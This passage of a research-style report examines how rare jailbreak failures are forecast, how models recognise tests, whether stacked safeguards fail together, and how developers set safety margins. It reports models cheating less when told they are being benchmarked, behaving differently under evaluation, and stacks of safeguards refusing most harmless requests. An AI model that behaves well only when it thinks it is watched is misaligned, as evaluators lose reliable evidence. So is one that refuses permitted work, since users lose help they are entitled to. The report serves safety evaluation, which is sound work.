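Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew at least 100 answers per request and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

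The method gives a single estimate without an uncertainty range, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work. Their experiments extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion would span six, though they expect the method to extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. The line is fitted to only ten points, so its slope may be slightly wrong, and the resulting forecast error grows the further the line is extended.

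### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also repeat the same request until one answer is harmful. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often this will work after *N* attempts per request. The method assumes that each request has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β).

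The attack success rate after *N* attempts is then:

1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + *N*)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + *N*)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part after the minus sign is the share of requests for which every attempt has failed. If the first *j* attempts at a request have failed, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + *j*). This probability falls as *j* grows because the easy requests drop out, leaving the harder ones.

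If α is 0.5 and β is 50, a single attempt succeeds about 1% of the time on average. The table compares this case with one in which every request has a success rate of exactly 1%.

| Attempts per request | Beta(0.5, 50) | Every request at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 42% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 78% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 93% | over 99.99% |

A test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish these two safeguards. If the rates vary this way, an evaluator who assumes they are equal will judge the safeguard much weaker than it is, forecasting near-certain success after 1,000 attempts when it would still block more than a fifth of the requests.

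The opposite mistake is to treat each request's measured success rate as its true rate. If the true rates follow a Beta(0.5, 50) distribution, about 58% of requests would show no successes in 100 attempts. An evaluator who set the rates for those requests to zero would predict that they never succeed, and so would forecast that about 42% of all requests succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, instead of 78%.

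Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting α and β to the counts of successes and failures, so that no successes in 100 attempts counts as evidence of a low rate, not of a zero rate. Their preferred forecast starts from the success rate measured after *n* attempts:

success after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − success after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α

This is an approximation for large numbers of attempts. In the example, extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 gives 82% instead of 78%, and the paper gives a small correction that removes the difference.

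They tested it on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 when they used the measured rates without adjustment. In one case the true rate was 88.0%, the unadjusted forecast was 65.4% and theirs was 88.9%. Their forecast was slightly too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by at most six points, which made the models look a little safer than they were.

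The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters succeeded less often than adding a machine-written ending to the request. By 15 attempts, altering letters had succeeded on more requests, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93%, compared with 75% for the machine-written ending. A developer who tested only one attempt per request would have focused on the wrong attack.

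This check extrapolated only tenfold. The formula also assumes a Beta distribution, which gives no request a success rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request eventually succeeds. That would be too pessimistic for a filter that always blocks certain requests. Finally, the forecast predicts what the judge will flag, including its false alarms.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

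Angell and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer to a given request with *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration. The estimate from *k* answers is:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The original model gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and the altered version gives it with probability *q*(*x*). The judge's verdict *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

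Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered version one time in five. In 500 answers, the altered version would produce about 100 harmful ones. If each was 2,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original, each would count as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The estimate would be 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate. An evaluator who drew 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

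The team makes the altered version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction that makes refusal less likely. Harmful answers remain rare if the shift is too weak. If it is too strong, the altered version gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. The team therefore tries different strengths, blends the two versions, or lets the altered version write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest.

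For five models, the estimates generally agreed with the results of drawing 10,000 answers from the original model, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This comparison is less informative about rarer failures. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average, so the benchmark is very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the experiment doesn't show whether those are right.

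Their most important finding for evaluators is that rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but the riskiest rewording had a 19% chance. An evaluator can therefore measure the risk of one wording very precisely and still be badly wrong about the risk when another user words the same request differently.

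To predict the risk from new wordings, the team combined estimates from many requests. If a share *F* of requests has a risk below some threshold, the probability that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. Estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But the team split the rephrased requests at random, so wordings of the same request may have ended up in both groups. That would make the task easier than predicting new requests.

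The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless the developer helps. Jones and colleagues' forecasts need a reliable elicitation probability for each test request. This method complements them because it can estimate the chance of any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

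### Can developers make rare failures easier to forecast?

Schwarzer and Niekum examined why the power-law forecast fails. Part of the error is noise, because the ten highest scores differ from one test to the next. Another part comes from fitting a straight line, which introduces error if the true relationship is curved. The most troublesome error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. All ten scores then come from common requests, and the forecast is usually too low.

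This seems to happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real chats and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had tended to be too high, but all their requests about a given substance came from one model following one instruction, so those requests were probably much more alike than real prompts are.

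If a model's behavior on common requests reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, no formula can forecast its rare failures from a test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model being tested to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, used the test to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error.

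In the main language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were far more effective than the others at extracting it, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecasting error about 60-fold, making the error itself about eight times smaller, whereas training the model simply to leak less reduced the squared error less than sixfold. But both kinds of training cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which made leaks so unlikely that the accuracy of the forecasts hardly matters.

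In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps that appeared in only a few layouts. Training for predictability reduced the squared error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training. It did better only when the researchers applied a simple statistical correction to both forecasts, which brought the reductions to 52-fold for predictability training and 26-fold for ordinary training.

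A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible is a better test of whether predictability is useful in itself. On the real toxic prompts, this version cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

This training can go wrong, because a forecast also becomes accurate if the model becomes as dangerous as predicted. When the researchers trained without a constraint against this and with a fixed split of the prompts, the forecasting error fell, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model might also learn to postpone its failures until after the part of the answer that is scored. The researchers checked for this in one version of the password game by sampling longer answers. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, while the trained model never did. The largest model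 they trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of their tasks were artificial, so the results don't yet show that the training works for the models that companies deploy.

### When use differs from the test

The basic forms of these forecasts assume that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the kinds of requests a model receives, and that real attackers may adapt. A prompt that one user in a hundred million would type by chance can become common the day after somebody posts it online. An attacker who searches for weaknesses doesn't draw prompts at random, and may find the riskiest one within a few hundred attempts.

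Ordinary changes in use can have a similar effect. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment contained the others. The squared forecasting error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that even when two sets of requests are almost identical by common statistical measures, the gap between their worst cases can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast about rare failures by showing that the test requests resemble real ones on average.

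When the researchers trained the model on samples of both kinds of prompt, the squared error fell about 59-fold, almost the same factor as without the mismatch. But the error started out larger, so it also ended up larger. Developers can collect such samples from earlier use or a limited release, and keep updating the forecast as people use the model, but neither approach can supply examples of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

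### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. The safeguard can then perform differently in use even if the requests are the same. Adding more test requests doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise measurement of how the model behaves in tests.

Many models can distinguish tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports evidence of this across 37 open models from seven families. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activations of six models to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one of each, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This doesn't establish that the models act on the difference, since the test prompts may simply be written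 in a different style.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it has detected a test, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The clearest evidence that tests can make models look worse comes from a November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

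The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warnings for planted instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

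There is also evidence that tests can make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in a situation that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment in one artificial setting, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 also cheats less when it works out for itself that it is being tested, tests will underestimate how often it cheats.

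Anthropic's audits suggest that recognizing a test often affects what its models do. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the document doesn't show whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know that the safety results are less certain, but they can't tell how to correct them.

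*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more reassuring 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. This avoided an overconfident statement but left the developer without an independent estimate.

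Since the bias has no fixed direction, evaluators can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. They can make tests more realistic, but models may recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI also finds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In its 2026 risk report, as Kumari describes it in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

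### How much can testing alone establish?

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that complex software was reliable enough for some critical systems. For airliners, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer has no other information about it. The probability that the program will run for another *t* hours without failing is then:

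*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure requires first observing a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

Someone with good reason to expect a program to be reliable needs less testing to be convinced, but the testing then adds little to their confidence. In one example, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but engineers can test it for only a thousand. To conclude from the test that the program meets this requirement, they would have to be nearly convinced of it before the test began.

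In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it takes to observe rare failures. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years, but a precise estimate would require several failures.

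Fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement did not help either. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later one takes longer to find. Using data from six real programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They identified an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Language models share some of this advantage because developers can run many copies at once. By the rule of three, about three billion independent requests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. A widely used model may answer that many requests in a few days.

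The answers still have to be judged, and at the 2.3% false positive rate of FAR.AI's judge, three billion harmless answers would produce about 69 million false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noticed a similar shift when they looked back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now about the testing equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit for all software, although others often said they had.

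The newer forecasting methods avoid part of the 1993 argument because they use more information from each test. A conventional program either passes or fails, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that software usually lacked anything like the measurable stress that lets an engineer judge how close a bridge is to breaking. A language model's elicitation probability is a roughly similar measure. But rephrasing a request can raise it from one in a million to one in five, and that sort of discontinuity made Littlewood and Strigini doubt extrapolation in software. A forecast for a billion requests based on a thousand therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, just as their million-hour figure depended mostly on what the engineers already believed.

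Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get the rest of its protection from separate safety systems.

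## Do several safeguards together protect as well as multiplication suggests?

Several safeguards together usually protect less well than multiplication suggests. Multiplying their miss rates gives the right combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently, and in most of the pairs that researchers have measured, an input that got past one safeguard was more likely than usual to get past the other. Adding a safeguard can still reduce the risk, especially if it works differently from the rest, but nobody can calculate by how much from separate tests of each one.

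### Multiplying miss rates

The separate safety systems in a nuclear plant are an example of *defence in depth*, in which a system has several protections, each meant to prevent an accident by itself. An accident then happens only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this principle. Anthropic likewise protects Fable 5 with several layers.

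If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, 0.25% of attacks (5% of 5%) get past both. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

Most real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual measure is φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether each layer misses a given attack. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks, and negative if they fail together less often than chance would produce. If both layers have the miss rate *p*, the share of attacks that gets past both is:

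*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.5, about 2.6% of attacks get past both, ten times the figure for independent layers. An attack that gets past the first layer then has a 53% chance of getting past the second, instead of 5%.

| φ | Both missed, if each layer misses 5% | Both missed, if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
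| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Even a weak correlation matters if the layers are good. A φ of 0.1 roughly triples the joint miss rate for the 5% layers but increases it elevenfold for the 1% layers. Simply multiplying the miss rates therefore produces the largest relative error for the best safeguards.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

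Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

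Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching does not fully explain them. For instance, when writing code to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

Most of the programmers who estimated their own program's reliability had guessed too low. An engineer could therefore have underestimated the reliability of each program and still greatly overestimated the reliability of the combination.

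The experiment used one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

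Eckhardt and Lee had a simple explanation for why programs written separately can fail together: some inputs are difficult for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write and check software. Suppose one system fails on input *x* with probability *b*(*x*) and the other with probability *t*(*x*), and that on any given input the two fail independently. Then:

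joint failure rate = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder for one system also tend to be harder for the other.

Two filters might each miss half of the hardest tenth of harmful requests and none of the rest. Each then misses 5% overall, so multiplication predicts that 0.25% get past both. But if their misses are independent within the hard tenth, a quarter of that tenth gets past both, which is 2.5% of all harmful requests. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.47, even though the filters may have no component in common. If an attacker works out which requests are hard and sends only those, 25% get through, a hundred times the predicted share.

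Littlewood and Miller showed that the covariance can also be negative if designers deliberately choose methods with different weaknesses. If the second filter failed only on a different tenth of the requests, no request would get past both.

### Seven safeguards around one model

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first paper to measure φ for a stack of jailbreak defences. It tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. Two were filters that look for unusual text, two were probes that read the model's internal activations, and one was a separate guard model that judged prompts and answers. The other two were an added instruction that encourages refusal and a program that alters each prompt in several ways and follows the majority of the answers. For each of 100 harmful requests, an attacking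 program targeted one safeguard at a time, searching for a prompt that would get past it.

In the study's first version, from August 2026, φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 in all fifteen pairs the team could measure, which looked like strong evidence that the safeguards shared weaknesses. But an earlier version of the experiment had used the same random numbers for the attacks on different safeguards. If two safeguards blocked nothing, the program would repeat the same search, and φ would be high no matter how the safeguards worked.

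The team corrected this, ran every attack three times and added a comparison with no safeguards. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had an average φ of 0.62. The fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly higher than the unprotected model's average. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily.

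The experiment therefore can't show whether protecting the same model gives these safeguards a shared weakness. Testing that would require keeping the safeguards the same and varying the model's safety training. φ is also not always informative about the safeguards themselves. When the team sent the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, two safeguards were perfectly correlated only because neither blocked any. The guard model stopped so many attacks that it had few failures to compare with those of other safeguards.

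Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked complete stacks of safeguards. The table compares the success rates of these attacks with rates predicted from the separate tests. For the predictions, a request is treated as unprotected only if every safeguard failed on it in those tests.

| Stack | Predicted | Best single safeguard | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six without the guard model, Vicuna | 47% | 65% | 57% |
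| The two probes, Vicuna | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Six without the guard model, Llama-2 | 1% | 5% | 6% |

Multiplying the attack success rates against each of the six safeguards on Vicuna gives about 14%, but the actual success rate against all six together was 57%. Much of this error comes from counting the model's own refusals six times, because each rate already counts the requests that the model refused by itself as failed attacks.

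The predictions in the table don't assume independence, but they still overestimated protection in three of the four stacks. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. If two attacks on an unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, and the correlation between their successes (φ) is 0.62, both succeed on only 67%. The same method would therefore predict some protection from a stack with no safeguards. The prediction for the two probes was also 67%, although neither probe had blocked any of the prompts that the search produced against it.

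The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26 for the guard model alone and 8 for the unprotected model. Counting the requests that at least one safeguard refused on its own would have predicted 60. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model thus roughly tripled refusals of harmless requests, while attack success fell from about 3% to 2%, a difference that could be chance. The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the harmful requests instead, 19% got past the guard model, although this attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

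### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

The seven jailbreak defences all protected the same model, and all but the guard model had little effect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) examined more effective layers for a different task. These layers were gates, which can check an AI agent's proposed action and block it before the agent runs a command or changes a file. One of the five gates was ordinary code with 174 text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Yang ran the gates on 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a correct gate would block.

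The pattern list missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the Claude judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives 1.4% of actions missed by both, and the actual figure was 1.3%, or seven actions. Two Claude judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of actions would have been missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

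equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) / log(typical miss rate)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two Claude judges were therefore worth log(0.052)/log(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. When Yang counted actions referred to a human as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the pattern list and a judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. Using judges from different companies helped little.

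A layer's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. Adding patterns for cloud services to the list cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

The results for the pattern list are encouraging, but they don't prove independence. No pair passed the formal independence test Yang had planned, and three of the four pairs had too little data to pass even if their layers had been perfectly independent. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' joint failures, depending on the measure Yang used, so the study doesn't show whether the judges also share some other weakness.

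The pattern list had an advantage it might not have elsewhere, because its developers had tuned it on some of the test cases and added patterns after seeing others. On a separate set of cases about cloud systems and similar subjects, it missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, pairing the list with a judge gave results only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Also, no attacker adapted to the gates, although someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

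### Could alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai ask the same question about the methods developers use, or might use, to make a model safe in the first place. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals.

Three of the techniques share five of these conditions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. A second technique uses an AI system's ratings instead. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable system supervises a more capable one. All three fit the standard way of training language models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A model that behaved well only to avoid being changed might get good ratings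 from both people and AI systems.

Two other techniques overlap much less. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activations and alters them directly. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly affects both is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

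This argument rests on how the techniques work rather than on measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Counting shared conditions isn't enough to calculate φ, because some conditions may be very unlikely, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may not both fail when it occurs. The more promising combination is also largely untested, since Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in training a leading general-purpose model. Still, the overlap is a good reason not to multiply the techniques' failure probabilities. A developer who uses both human and AI ratings, for example, has little basis for treating them as independent protections.

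### What correlated layers still add

Correlated layers can still be useful. Even with a φ of 0.5, adding a second layer that also misses 5% of attacks cuts the share that get through from 5% to 2.6%.

A recent repeat of the 1986 experiment supports this. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same anti-missile specification to AI coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the initial tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. More than half of the pairs of failing programs from different agents failed on exactly the same cases.

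Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting eliminated mistakes that only one program in a group made, including most of the mistakes in a program that had failed 10,469 times. It did not eliminate a geometrical mistake that many programs shared, and the groups that still failed did so about 416 times on average. Safeguards usually don't need a majority, because a single layer can block a request, but like voting, they don't help against attacks that every layer misses.

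Using models from different companies therefore isn't enough to make safeguards independent. Agents from different companies made the same geometrical mistake, and judges from different companies missed many of the same actions. Ghanem argues that ordinary code and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Yang's results for the pattern list fit this view, as does the earlier experiment in which a filter in ordinary code kept secrets safe after every model-based defence had failed. But a layer also has to be good at its task. One that misses 53% of dangerous actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are independent.

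### Testing the whole stack

To find out how well a stack works, an evaluator has to attack all of it at once, with the layers in the order they will run and an attacker who adapts to the combination. The evaluator also needs more than one kind of attack, because Alotaibi and colleagues got quite different results for the guard model from two kinds. The tests need to be repeated, too. After two runs on Llama-2, no pair of safeguards had a higher φ than the unprotected model, but with a third run, that baseline varied too much to support any conclusion.

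The evaluator should also repeat the attacks with one layer removed at a time and send harmless requests to the complete stack, because refusal rates measured separately for each layer can be misleading.

If a layer can refer a case to a human, how well it protects depends on whether anybody will review that case. The OpenAI judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, and changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Unless the evaluator knows how the human review will work, it is safer to report both figures.

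Multiplication can also give failure rates that are too low to test. If two layers each miss one attack in a thousand, multiplying those rates predicts that one in a million gets past both, and confirming that would take about three million independent attacks with none succeeding. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must be extremely reliable, and that other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

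## How large a safety margin do developers leave, and how do they set it?

Developers leave safety margins in several places, but they rarely publish the size of these margins and set most of them by judgement. Anthropic included a numerical margin in its safety policy in 2023 but removed it thirteen months later because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. A margin's size means little by itself, because the protection it gives depends on how uncertain the quantities on either side are.

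A *safety margin* is a gap deliberately left between a system's expected state and the point at which it becomes unsafe. A developer can leave this room for error even when testing can't prove that a stack of safeguards is good enough.

### What a margin is worth

Structural engineers express a margin as a *factor of safety*:

factor of safety = capacity / demand

A beam that can carry 15 tonnes, under a load of 10 tonnes, has a factor of safety of 1.5. But both figures are averages. Some beams are weaker than others and some days bring heavier loads, and the beam breaks if its actual strength is below the actual load. The *reliability index*, β, takes this variation into account:

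β = (average capacity − average demand) / √(σ_C² + σ_D²)

Here σ_C and σ_D are the standard deviations of capacity and demand, which measure how far each typically is from its average. If capacity and demand are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than β standard deviations below its average.

Suppose the strength and the load each have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, which is 1.5 tonnes for the strength and 1 tonne for the load. Then β is 5/1.80, or 2.77, and the beam has a 0.3% chance of failing. If the standard deviations are 20% of the averages, β halves and the chance of failure rises to 8%.

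| Variation in strength and in load | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.55 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 10% | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 8% |
| 30% | 0.92 | 18% |

The factor of safety is 1.5 in every row. With 20% variation, the engineer would have to raise it to about 2.5 to bring the chance of failure back to 0.3%. A margin also shrinks if the load grows. With 10% variation, a 20% increase in the average load raises the chance of failure from 0.3% to about 6%.

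This calculation applies only loosely to AI because an attacker, unlike the load on a bridge, looks for the weakest point in a safeguard and may try many times. The very small probability in the top row also depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, where there is rarely enough data to check it. Still, anyone who relies on a margin in an AI system needs to know how far off the estimates behind it might be.

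AI developers use three main kinds of safety margin. They block some requests that are probably harmless, they act before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and they try to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

A classifier typically scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. A cut-off of 2 would miss 2.3% of harmful requests and block 2.3% of harmless ones. A cut-off of 1 would miss only 0.13% of harmful requests but block 16% of harmless ones. If an attacker can reword harmful requests so that they score 2 points lower, half of them would get past the cut-off of 2, but only 16% would get past the cut-off of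 1.

Fable 5's classifiers were deliberately strict. According to Anthropic, a request had to look very clearly safe to get through them, and this safety margin was "much larger than in any prior launch".

In a post about the classifiers, Anthropic says they are meant to block prohibited cybersecurity uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Much of the safety margin consists of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks "a large fraction". The margin also includes some ordinary work, such as debugging.

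Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A technique that shifts the boundary only slightly lets through requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful, while the dangerous ones stay blocked. This works if the most dangerous requests are also the hardest to get past the classifier. But a classifier can only score how harmful a request looks, and many jailbreaks work by changing how it looks, so the margin protects much better against weak disguises than strong ones. A well-disguised request for an exploit may score as less harmful than a clumsily worded homework question.

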